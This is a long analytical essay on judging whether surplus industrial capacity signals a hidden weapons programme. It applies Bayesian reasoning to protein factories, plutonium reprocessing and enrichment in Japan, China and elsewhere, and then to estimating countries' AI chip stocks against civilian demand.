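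Central planning makes estimates of civilian need less reliable. If outsiders have no sales or price data and can estimate need only to within 50%, a state could hide 5,000 cubic metres, or 25 such plants, in the same large industry. An apparent surplus reveals less when the civilian sector is larger and its size depends less on paying customers. A state with a great deal of AI compute might similarly hide a forbidden project that needed only a small share of it.

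Suppose that in a large planned industry only 25% of weapons programmes have a surplus that outsiders can see, instead of the 80% in the earlier example, while the figure for peaceful programmes stays at 20%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.25, and finding a surplus raises the probability of a weapons programme only from 10% to 12%. Finding no surplus lowers it only to about 9%.

An analyst can reduce the error by comparing capacity with need at a single plant instead of across an industry. The base at Stepnogorsk, for example, had ten large fermenters, far more than it needed for its few civilian products. But to make that comparison, an outsider would have had to know that the base was separate from the Progress factory next door, and what each made.

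## Prestige, industrial policy and momentum as causes of surplus

In 1976 BP and an Italian partner completed a factory at Sarroch, in Sardinia, that could make 100,000 tonnes of animal feed a year from petroleum products. Italy's health ministry would not approve the feed, and two years later the owners dismantled the factory. Iraq later claimed falsely that its plant at Al Hakam was for making animal feed, but the Sardinian factory really was built for that purpose. If innocent failures on this scale are common, the argument from surplus capacity is much weaker, because its third premise is that innocent causes seldom produce a large surplus.

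Prestige, industrial policy and bureaucratic momentum are three causes of surplus capacity. A government or company seeking prestige wants capacity as a symbol, whatever the demand for its product. Under an industrial policy, a government supports capacity ahead of demand to create an industry or make supplies more secure. Momentum keeps a project going after the forecast that justified it has proved wrong, because people have invested money in it and their contracts and careers depend on it.

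Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, describes a view that countries such as Malawi and Nepal founded national airlines for prestige, because their leaders believed a modern state had to have one whether or not it made economic sense. Prestige of this kind explains why a plant exists better than why it is too big, since one plant is enough for a symbol. Brazil's uranium enrichment plant at Resende may be an example. It put Brazil among the few countries that enrich uranium, but it has no surplus capacity and has never been able to supply all the fuel for the country's two power reactors.

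### Europe's protein factories

In the 1960s single-cell protein, the microbial feed that Iraq later claimed to make, looked like a good investment. Companies could grow the microbes on oil products, which were cheap and getting cheaper, while soya meal, the rival feed, was relatively expensive. Forecasters also expected a worldwide protein shortage. But oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, soya became cheaper in real terms, and almost all the oil and chemical companies gave up on single-cell protein. Howells (1989) interviewed 32 managers about this reversal for *A Case Study in the Management of Technical Innovation*.

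By then, BP, Britain's ICI and Italy's Liquichimica had built large commercial plants. *BP Proteins* (Laine, 1973), presented at a United Nations meeting, describes two smaller plants that BP had also built.

| Plant | Capacity (tonnes a year) | Use | Outcome |
|---|---:|---|---|
| BP, Grangemouth (Scotland) | 4,000 | Up to 1,000 tonnes a year | No marked increase expected in 1976 |
| BP, Lavera (France) | 20,000 | Two to three years of production | Closed in 1976 |
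| BP and ANIC, Sarroch | 100,000 | No approval to sell | Dismantled in 1978 |
| Liquichimica, Calabria | 100,000 | No approval to sell | Closed in 1978 |
| ICI, Billingham (England) | 70,000 | About 4,000 tonnes a month in 1981 | Unused in 1984 |

The output figure for Grangemouth comes from a minister's answer to Parliament in Hansard (1976), and the figure for ICI comes from The Economist's *Protein made from bugs*. Producing 4,000 tonnes a month for a year would have used about 70% of the ICI plant's capacity, but in 1980 ICI had run the plant only for short periods.

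Nebbia's *Sulle proteine dal petrolio* (1980) put the cost of building Sarroch at about £30 million in 1975 money. Managers told Howells that taking a project as far as a full-scale plant cost £200–300 million in 1989 money, including research. Western companies and institutes spent roughly £1 billion on the technology altogether.

ICI built too large a plant, partly out of pride and partly for engineering reasons. Its marketing manager, Saxton, said in hindsight that a 25,000-tonne plant would have better suited the market for a milk substitute for veal calves. The engineers wanted more than 50,000 tonnes to lower the cost per tonne. There was also a feeling that "if ICI were going to be in, it should be done properly". Tax relief and a regional grant cut the cash cost to about 28% of the price, which made a large plant easier to justify. Nearly two thirds of ICI's capacity was surplus from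 the day the plant opened, measured against the size Saxton would have chosen.

Industrial policy had a stronger effect in Calabria. Liquichimica planned to build beside its refinery in Sicily, but the Italian government asked the company's president to invest in the southern mainland instead and heavily subsidised the project. "They paid us, that's why we did as they wanted," one manager said. The new site needed its own steam, power, water and port, so the company added two more factories, for citric acid and fatty acids, to share the fixed costs. When approval for the protein did not come, Liquichimica ran the citric acid factory alone for a year at a loss, because it was paying for services designed for all three. An outsider would have seen surplus capacity in almost everything at the site, for reasons that had more to do with jobs in southern Italy than with protein.

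Momentum then kept the projects going after their forecasts had failed. Liquichimica continued after the 1973 oil shock because, according to the same manager, it had already spent most of the money. BP had accepted by 1975 that the rise in oil prices was permanent, but it and its partner still finished the Sarroch plant the following year. In 1981 ICI was considering a second plant, of 250,000 tonnes, though it had not yet found a secure market for the first plant's output.

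All three large plants ended up with far more capacity than their owners could profitably use. Howells chose the industry partly because managers of failed projects would talk freely, so these cases do not show how often peaceful projects fail in general. They suggest, though, that the rate varies a great deal between industries. An innocent surplus is likely where companies must build big before they know the price of their product and a government pays part of the cost. AI data centres may be another such case. An innocent surplus is much less likely for something like hospital growth medium, which has a steady use and is easy to reorder.

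### THORP and its unused plutonium

Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield, separated plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. According to World Nuclear News' *Reprocessing ceases at UK's Thorp plant*, it opened in 1994, cost £1.8 billion and earned an estimated £9 billion. It reprocessed 9,331 tonnes of fuel, about 91% of the 10,229 tonnes it had under contract at opening, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Sellafield's THORP reprocessing plant shut down* (2018). By that measure it was hardly oversized, although the work took 24 years.

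The plant lacked new business because most customers had decided to store their used fuel instead. In 2012 its owners chose to close it once they had completed the existing contracts, which took another six years. The British government's *What is Thorp?* puts the total reprocessed by 2012 at 7,000 tonnes, so about a quarter of the plant's lifetime work came after the decision to close. This momentum had a legitimate cause, since the owners were keeping their commitments to customers.

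The larger surplus was the plutonium THORP recovered, an estimated 56 tonnes, most of which was still unused when the plant closed. Some had belonged to foreign customers who had no use for it either and transferred it to British ownership. The IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so 56 tonnes would be enough for 7,000. Britain already had nuclear weapons, so nobody needed this stock as evidence that it wanted them. But the case shows that a peaceful business can leave behind a very large amount of weapons-usable material with no civilian customer, a problem that Japan's Rokkasho plant also raises.

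### When the same motives build bombs

If a surplus of civilian plant came from prestige or bureaucratic self-interest, the programme is not necessarily peaceful, because the same motives can lead a state to build nuclear weapons. Sagan sets out three models of why states build them. In the *security model*, they do so to counter a foreign threat. In the *domestic politics model*, scientists, officers or politicians push for the bomb because they gain from it. In the *norms model*, leaders want it as a symbol of a modern or important state.

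His main example of domestic politics is India's nuclear test of 1974. China had tested a bomb ten years earlier, but India had not responded with a crash programme. Scientists at India's Atomic Energy Commission lobbied the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, who approved a test without asking the armed forces how they would use such a weapon. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the test. On this view, India's civilian nuclear industry, embarrassed by cost overruns and safety problems, allied itself with supporters of the bomb to justify its funding. The failings of the civilian programme may therefore have been one of the reasons for India's weapons work, although such failings are often the innocent explanation for idle plant.

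South Africa's programme also seems to have begun with civilian interests. The nuclear power and mining industries wanted explosives for mining, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. Sagan's example of the norms model is France, whose prime minister started secret weapons research in 1954, two years before the Suez crisis that people often give as the reason. Charles de Gaulle later treated the bomb mainly as a mark of national independence.

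Sagan accepts that his evidence on India falls short of proof. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that domestic politics and norms matter, but that security concerns underlie both. That may be right, and if so, prestige would be an even less reassuring explanation for surplus capacity, because a government that talks about national standing might also be worried about its neighbours.

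Managers' accounts of the protein projects show a similar pattern. Treeby, of the food company RHM, thought that the people running ICI's project "wanted reasons to develop this technology because they believed in it". In Sagan's domestic politics model, nuclear weapons programmes are "solutions looking for a problem". The enthusiasts at ICI settled on pig feed as a use for their technology, but in another organisation they might have found a military sponsor.

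Suppose investigators find a prestige motive in 50% of peaceful programmes with a surplus and 40% of weapons programmes with one (these figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of weapons to peaceful is then 0.8. If the surplus had raised the probability of a weapons programme to 31%, finding the motive would lower it only to 26%.

### Telling an innocent surplus from a military one

The equipment itself does little to distinguish civilian production from weapons production. BP's process, as Laine described it, used sterilising filters, centrifuges and a spray drier, all of which would also be useful for making biological agents. The owners' behaviour is more informative, although a determined government could imitate much of it.

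An innocent project in an open society usually causes public argument about money. British MPs could ask how much protein was being made from hydrocarbons and get an answer. In Italy, Nebbia publicly called the decision to build the protein plants imprudent and economically wrong. It is easier to publish a false budget than to invent critics who have their own information and reasons to object. The absence of such critics means little in a dictatorship, where people may be just as afraid to criticise a real feed factory. Private companies can be secretive too. BP and Liquichimica refused to discuss rumours that they planned to sell their protein as human food.

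A failed demand forecast is good evidence that a surplus is innocent if someone recorded it before construction and it justifies the size of the plant. Oil and soya prices are public, so anyone can check why the protein factories stopped making economic sense. Paperwork that appears later is much weaker evidence, as Iraq showed when it "recreated" its hospital records. A patient government could still commission an optimistic forecast before construction at little cost, so a forecast is more convincing if banks or customers risked their own money on it.

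Foreign partners are harder to fake because they see the designs and may lose money if the business is a sham. THORP had 30 customers in nine countries, and according to the Energy Institute's *Thorp nuclear reprocessing comes to an end*, its future customers paid for its construction. But a partner may not see everything a plant is used for. Iraq made botulinum toxin in a genuine vaccine plant that a foreign company had built. A state under sanctions may also have no partners, even for a civilian project.

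Idleness and guards are the weakest of these signs. ICI's protein plant and the Soviet mobilisation workshops were both idle in 1984, but managers kept the workshops ready for war. Any plant that handles plutonium needs guards, and a government can withdraw them in a day. Spending to keep idle equipment and its staff ready is a stronger sign. ICI turned its protein pilot plant over to a joint venture with RHM, which used it to make the fungus in the meat substitute Quorn. A state holding fermenters in reserve for a crisis would be less likely to release them for food production.

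Closing a plant is the most expensive sign of peaceful intent to fake, provided that the owner really destroys the equipment. BP and its partner lost a nearly new factory when they dismantled the Sarroch plant. Suppose that 60% of peaceful owners of a failed plant dismantle it within five years, but only 10% of states that want it for weapons do. An observer who initially put the probability of a weapons programme at 15% would lower it to about 3% if the plant was dismantled in that time, and raise it to about 28% if it was still standing. These figures are invented, and 60% may be too high, because peaceful owners often have reasons to wait. Italian trade unions opposed destroying the protein factories, and Nebbia agreed with them, because the same equipment could make protein from farm waste. A state that wants weapons can also close a plant after making all the material it needs, or move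 the work to a secret site.

Al Hakam looks much more suspicious beside the European plants than it does alone. Making protein in an oil-producing country was a reasonable idea. In 1981 The Economist reported that several Arab countries were designing plants of 50,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, to use natural gas they were otherwise burning off. The idea has since revived, and Protein Production Technology's *SIIG and Unibio plan world's largest single-cell protein plant in Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a joint venture that intends to start at 50,000 tonnes. But the largest fermenter Iraq planned for Al Hakam would have made about 500 tonnes, half the capacity of ICI's pilot plant. Sanctions cannot explain why Iraq built the factory without a foreign contractor, because the United Nations imposed them two years later.

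## Why allies and adversaries are judged differently for the same surplus

Japan owns enough separated plutonium for more than 5,000 bombs and has few reactors that can use it, but its allies mostly treat this as a failure of planning. China is building plants that could separate plutonium at about the same rate, and American defence reports link its programme to weapons. The difference in treatment may be sound reasoning, since the two countries have different records, or it may be prejudice.

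### Plutonium in Japan and China

Manufacturers can mix plutonium from used reactor fuel with uranium to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office, puts the country's separated plutonium at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about 1,240 bombs.

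Japan's unfinished reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would yield 6.6 tonnes of plutonium (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*). Four of the Japanese reactors now running can use MOX, a fuel that contains plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected them to use about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in the financial year 2026, so Rokkasho at full capacity would separate plutonium about nine times as fast as Japan uses it.

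As with Europe's protein factories, the original forecast for Rokkasho failed. Japan had planned a fleet of breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume but need a large stock to start. After a fire at the prototype in 1995, it postponed them indefinitely. In 1997 the power companies announced that 16 to 18 ordinary reactors would use 7 to 11 tonnes of plutonium a year by 2010, but by the end of 2021 they had used only 4.7 tonnes in total. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Japan updates MOX fuel plans*, the companies still aim to have 12 reactors using MOX, a fuel that contains plutonium, by 2030. Their 2022 plan put demand in 2030 at about 6.6 tonnes, the same as Rokkasho's full output. The companies missed their earlier target by a wide margin, so a new plan that matches the plant's capacity is weak evidence of need.

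Japan has a civilian reason to finish the plant even if nobody wants the plutonium, because its power stations need somewhere to send their used fuel. Storage at the Takahama station is about 90% full, and the local government has pressed the owner to deal with it. But some Japanese politicians have also valued the option of making weapons. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, who later became prime minister, said that commercial reactors gave Japan a tacit nuclear deterrent because they would let the country make a warhead quickly. His remark is similar to Salehi's about Iran having made the gearbox and the engine.

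China's three reprocessing plants are in Gansu province. Each can treat 200 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium. In *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (2026), Hui Zhang, a nuclear analyst at Harvard, used satellite images of steam and other accounts to infer that the first plant had opened by mid-2025. The second was complete and the third was under construction. The likely users of the plutonium are two CFR-600 fast breeder reactors, each of which would need about 1 tonne a year if it ran on MOX, a plutonium-uranium fuel. However, Zhang reports in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (2026) that both seem to be using Russian uranium instead.

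| | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium output at full capacity | 6.6 tonnes a year | About 6 tonnes a year from three plants |
| Present use | About 0.7 tonnes a year | None, if both fast reactors use Russian uranium |
| Use if plans succeed | About 6.6 tonnes a year in 12 reactors | About 2 tonnes a year in two fast reactors |
| Separated civilian stock | 44.4 tonnes | Perhaps 4 to 5 tonnes |
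| Latest official stock figure | End of 2025 | End of 2016 |

China's planned capacity is harder to justify by the needs of its known reactors, but Japan's stock is about ten times as large. An analyst who knew only the quantities would have no strong reason to suspect one country much more than the other.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) states that the CFR-600s will "reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium". An earlier edition went further, concluding that China would probably use its breeder reactors and reprocessing plants to make plutonium for weapons, according to The Washington Times (2024). An American defence official told Congress that "breeder reactors are for plutonium, and plutonium is for weapons", which would also imply that Japan's breeder programme was for weapons.

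Some evidence also counts against the weapons explanation. According to Zhang, China is not allowed to put material from these reactors to military use, because they use Russian fuel and technology. Rust, in *Is Russia Helping China Expand Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, calls it misleading to present the Russian fuel deal as support for Chinese warheads. The restriction depends on China keeping its word, but violating it would put China in conflict with Russia, its fuel supplier.

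Apart from American hostility, China differs from Japan because it is a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, with about 600 warheads and more in production. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, observes that continued expansion would probably require more fissile material. Even a friendly observer should therefore think it fairly likely that at least one Chinese nuclear plant has a military use. Japan would break the NPT by making warheads, but China would not.

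### China's spare enrichment

*China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (Zhang, 2026) applies the surplus-capacity argument to China's enrichment plants, whose capacity has roughly doubled since 2020 to about 15.4 million SWU a year. From 2010 to 2025, China produced about 92 million SWU of enrichment, imported 54 million and exported 17 million, while its reactors needed 89 million. That leaves a surplus of about 41 million SWU, enough to fuel its present reactors for five or six years at the rates used earlier for Bushehr.

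Most of this surplus comes from imports, because China's own plants produced only slightly more than its reactors needed. A government might build up such a reserve because it worried about losing foreign supplies, or because it wanted to free its own plants for weapons work.

The surplus is also far larger than the projected arsenal needs. Zhang estimates that China would need about 6 more tonnes of highly enriched uranium to reach 1,000 warheads. By the formula used for Iran, producing it would take about 1.2 million SWU, or less than three months of output from the Emeishan plant, which Zhang considers the most likely source. China could have made that much without leaving any noticeable surplus. A reserve as large as those of other nuclear powers would take about 13 million SWU.

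Zhang's better evidence is that Emeishan lies outside civilian regulation, while China has offered its two other large plants for IAEA inspection. The timing matches less closely than Zhang suggests, because China's arsenal had already grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to around 600 by 2024, the year enrichment capacity jumped by nearly 40%. Zhang calls the evidence circumstantial, which seems right.

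### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

South Korea has 26 power reactors and no enrichment plant. The reactors need roughly 2.6 million SWU a year, so a first plant would probably be too small to meet that need. But South Korea ran a weapons programme in the 1970s, and in 2000 its scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium to as much as 77% without telling the IAEA. The United States nevertheless supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes in a joint fact sheet of November 2025.

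Saudi Arabia had no power reactors when its energy minister said in January 2025 that it would enrich uranium and sell it. The entire capacity of a Saudi enrichment plant would be surplus to the country's present consumption. In 2018 the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible.

The United States and Saudi Arabia announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement. Documents that the Trump administration sent to Congress, which the Associated Press described in February 2026, appeared to leave open the possibility of Saudi enrichment without requiring the Additional Protocol. The United Arab Emirates had renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its own agreement with Washington in 2009. Meanwhile, the United States was pressing Iran to give up the enrichment it already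 had.

### One surplus, two priors

Bayes' rule gives the best defence of unequal treatment. Suppose that two states have identical surpluses and that the likelihood ratio is 4 for both. An observer gives the trusted state a prior of 1% and the distrusted one a prior of 30%:

Trusted state: 1/99 × 4 = 4/99, a probability of about 4%

Distrusted state: 30/70 × 4 = 120/70, a probability of about 63%

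The observer has applied the same standard of evidence to both states. The surplus multiplies the odds of weapons intent by four in each case, but the trusted state is still probably peaceful, while the other probably is not. Raising the probability of weapons intent in the trusted state to 63% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 170. Three independent signs with a ratio of 4 each would raise it only to 39%, and a fourth would raise it to 72%.

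This defence works only if the priors are reasonable. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, 10 of the 31 countries that had enrichment or reprocessing plants acquired nuclear weapons, which is close to the higher prior. At least six others ran weapons programmes without completing a bomb: Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. Counting them gives 16 of 31, or about half. Because these rates cover only countries with such plants, an observer who starts from them has already counted some of the evidence that the plant provides.

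A narrower comparison gives a very different rate. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all run enrichment or reprocessing plants under IAEA inspection, and none has built a bomb. But four countries are too few to justify a prior of 1%, because even if one in five such countries built a bomb, there would be a 41% chance of finding none among four. An analyst can also assume the answer when choosing which countries to count. Iran enriched uranium under inspection for years without building a bomb, so leaving it off the list because it seems suspicious makes the base rate look safer for everyone else.

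A prior as low as 1% must therefore depend on facts about the particular state. The inspection record is probably the best of these. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities, but it could not give the same assurance about Iran. A clean record deserves less weight where inspectors had poor access or missed something, as they did at Iraq's Al Dawrah vaccine plant.

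Past weapons work should raise an analyst's initial estimate of the likelihood that a state is seeking a bomb, because its leaders once wanted one and some of the expertise may survive. That work should count for less as governments and threats change. An analyst who gives little weight to South Korea's programme of the 1970s needs a reason to give more to Iran's programme before 2003. One possible reason is that Iran has not answered the IAEA's questions about its programme, while South Korea cooperated after its secret experiments came to light.

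An alliance can lower the prior probability that a state wants its own bomb by giving it less need for one, but only if its government believes the ally's promise of protection. South Korea began its weapons programme under American protection, when its leaders feared that the United States was pulling out.

Openness helps outsiders check a state's account of itself. Japan publishes its plutonium holdings to the kilogram, while China stopped reporting its civilian stock in 2017. But Matsukubo complains in *Reference Material* that Japan's figures have been less detailed since the release for the end of 2022, because they combine the holdings of two operators that used to appear separately. An analyst who thinks Japan is less likely to intend to build weapons because it is open should be prepared to raise that estimate if the figures keep getting less detailed.

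### How suspicion confirms itself

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information into what they already believe. He thought this was sometimes rational, since nobody can reconsider every belief whenever a new fact arrives. The danger is that observers treat an ambiguous act as independent support for their view of a state, when it seems to support that view only because they already hold it. Observers also tend to see other governments as more coordinated than they are, so they may mistake disorganization for a plan. The many delays at Japan's Rokkasho plant look like poor management, but similar delays in a hostile country might look like deliberate concealment.

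Counting the same evidence twice makes the problem worse. Suppose an agency starts with a prior of 10% and raises it to 31% after finding a surplus. A year later, a new team takes "about 30%" as its prior, counts the same surplus again and arrives at 63%. There is no new evidence, so the probability should still be 31%. The 30% prior for the distrusted state in the earlier calculation could easily have arisen this way.

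Governments may also find more surpluses in adversaries because they search harder. If a peaceful state has a 20% chance of showing a surplus in any one industry, analysts who examine ten unrelated industries have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If they examine only one industry in an ally, the chance is 20%. Analysts can correct for this by reporting how many industries they checked without finding a surplus.

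Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. It finds that intelligence agencies tended to judge intentions from military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to track, while political leaders relied more on vivid events and their own impressions of foreign leaders. If this holds for dual-use facilities, agencies will give a lot of weight to an adversary's capacity, while a president who likes an allied leader may give little weight to the ally's. Neither approach measures how often peaceful states build more capacity than they need.

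The political scientist Alexander Wendt gave a well-known defence of judging friends and enemies differently in *Constructing International Politics* (1995). He wrote that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones because of the relationships between the countries. His argument is persuasive about danger, but it doesn't bear directly on hidden purpose, because everyone in his example knows that both states have the bomb and they differ in what they might do with it.

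A government may respond to a lower probability when the consequences would be worse. If it thinks an adversary's bomb would do ten times as much harm as an ally's, a 4% chance of the first matters as much as a 40% chance of the second. It should explain its policy in those terms. If it instead raises its probability estimate because the outcome would be frightening, it presents a judgement about harm as a claim of fact.

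Hostility can still be evidence about motives, since a state that fears attack has more reason to want a bomb. But the fear may be partly a response to other states' suspicion. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese sources that describe the country's nuclear force as following its leaders' judgements about who the main adversary is. If so, American measures against a feared build-up could encourage China to build more, and the additional warheads would not show that the original suspicion was correct.

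### The charge of double standards

China does not share Washington's trust in Tokyo, and it has applied the argument from surplus capacity to Japan. In 2015 China's disarmament ambassador, Fu Cong, told a United Nations committee that Japan's stocks of nuclear material exceeded its legitimate needs, and that the plutonium then in Japan was enough for 1,350 warheads. How suspicious a surplus looks depends on the observer's prior beliefs as well as on the state being judged.

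Governments under suspicion also complain that the treaty system is unequal. The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and critics say the five have done too little to disarm. Iran points to Israel, which never joined the treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. India also stayed outside and tested a bomb, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted it from their usual trade restrictions. A country that joined the treaty can reasonably ask why it should face stricter limits than one that refused.

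The complaint is stronger against unequal rules than against unequal suspicion. Article IV gives all members without nuclear weapons the same rights, but it does not oblige others to think them equally likely to misuse nuclear technology. Inspectors can check a state with a record of violations more closely without denying it those rights. But exempting a state from checks because it is an ally would not be a judgment about risk. Allowing Saudi enrichment without the Additional Protocol would come close to such an exemption, because inspectors would have less chance to find evidence of misuse.

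### A test for a justified prior

An analyst can check whether a prior is justified by treating it as a claim that needs its own evidence:

1. Write down the prior and the reasons for it before considering the surplus, leaving out anything inferred from the surplus itself.
2. Change the country's name. Each reason should count just as much against an ally with the same record and the same motives.
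3. State in advance what would lower the probability. With a prior of 30% and the figures used here, finding no surplus should reduce it to about 10%.
4. Compare old estimates with what later came to light. About three in ten states given a prior of 30% should turn out to have had weapons programmes.

Too few states have sought nuclear weapons for the fourth check to settle much, but the second is easy to apply. A fairly high prior for Iran passes it, because undeclared nuclear work and restricted inspections would be worrying in any country. A low prior for Japan mostly passes too, because of its inspection record and published accounts. A very low prior for Saudi Arabia is harder to defend. The kingdom has no known history of enrichment, but an enrichment plant there would have no reactors to supply, and the crown prince has said publicly under what circumstances he would want a bomb. American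 officials would probably not accept enrichment plans on such easy terms from an unfriendly government with the same record.

The 2002 American estimate of Iraq would have passed the second check but failed the third, because it barely fell when inspectors returned and found no stockpiles or active programmes.

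## Measuring a country's AI compute against its civilian demand

No country publishes accounts of its AI chips as Japan does of its plutonium. To apply the argument from surplus capacity to AI, an analyst must therefore estimate both how much compute a country has and how much its civilian users need. Estimates of compute are rough but usable, while estimates of civilian need are so uncertain that it is hard to say whether any country has a surplus.

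### Counting a country's chips

Most counts of AI chips begin with sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, divides a company's revenue from AI chips by their average price. The American company AMD earned more than $5 billion from its AI chips in 2024, when its main model cost $10,000 to $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 chips. Chinese companies disclose less. Estimates of 2025 production by Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, range from 200,000 chips, a figure from the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, though the lower figure may leave out chips with foreign parts.

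Sales figures give a world total, and customs records help divide it among countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from them that 72% of AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records can also expose smuggling, because the exporting and importing countries should both record a shipment. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

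Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. This increase is harder to interpret because, as Tom's Hardware noted, Malaysia might have been building a cloud industry or passing chips on to China.

Satellite images can help show how much compute a large data centre holds. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to estimate the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Streaks of colour over the cooling towers show that the fans are turning, so the building below is probably in use. The analysts estimated from the cooling equipment that the computers could draw 170 megawatts in August 2026. They then used company disclosures and assumptions about the chips inside to convert this figure into 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of an H100 chip from the American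 company Nvidia.

That is about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's projections imply only about 270 for a building due to open on the same campus in 2028 with a newer Huawei chip. An analyst who knew the power supply but not the chip type could therefore misjudge the site's compute by nearly a factor of two. A small cluster inside an ordinary data centre might not show up in the images.

Because chips differ so much, analysts convert each model into H100e before adding them up:

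H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Zakaria wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the compute in foreign chips that Chinese buyers bought legally, some of them before the United States tightened its export controls.

| Chip | Number (thousands) | H100e per chip | Total H100e (thousands) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
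| Nvidia A100 | 198 | 0.32 | 62 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121 | 0.32 | 38 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116 | 1.00 | 116 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495 | 0.15 | 224 |
| AMD MI250X | 3 | 0.19 | 1 |
| AMD MI308X | 33 | 0.66 | 22 |
| All | 1,966 | 0.24 | 463 |

Nearly two million chips, including H20s, come to only 463,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). But the H20 has fast memory, which matters a great deal for serving (running a trained model for its users), and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than the H100 for serving. If each H20 counted as one H100, the same chips would come to 1.73 million H100e. AI has no unit that treats training and serving alike, whereas a separative work unit measures the same enrichment work whether a plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material. Training and serving capacity can also grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew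 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times.

Zakaria estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e in total, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips supply about 904,000 and smuggled ones about 452,000. The largest part, about a million, is chips outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. Zakaria considers this part the least certain.

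### The estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be roughly a third of China's compute, not counting chips rented abroad.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the AI compute smuggled into China. The first starts from public allegations that chips were diverted from their approved destinations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid that market. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with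 random values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about 530,000 H100e for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second.

The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it. The median estimate of 530,000 H100e therefore implies that known cases account for about 130,000 H100e smuggled into China. Given the same cases, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10% and about 160,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

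The resale estimate has a similar weakness. It puts the number of sellers in 2024 at 38 to 150, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It overlaps well with the diversion estimate, but the two share some cases, so the agreement is only partial confirmation. Averaging them narrows the interval, perhaps too much if they share errors.

One new case can change such estimates considerably. Zakaria's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after American prosecutors announced charges against employees of the server maker Supermicro.

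### Why demand is harder to estimate

Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article to Zakaria's, approached the question from the other side by adding up China's AI workloads. The calculation has four steps:

1. Serving all of China's chatbots, business software, video generators and other AI products takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips used for serving are busy only about 55% of the time, so this requires 431,000.
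2. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, this requires another 128,000.
3. China therefore needs at least 558,000 H100e.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, so its total stock is about 2.8 million.

Corvino and Zakaria worked separately and arrived at almost the same number, but their agreement is limited support for it because Corvino's total depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of the chips are in use. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The 20% figure may also count some idle time twice, because step 1 already allows for chips waiting between requests. Applying it directly to the number of chips at work at an average moment would give a total of only about 1.4 million.

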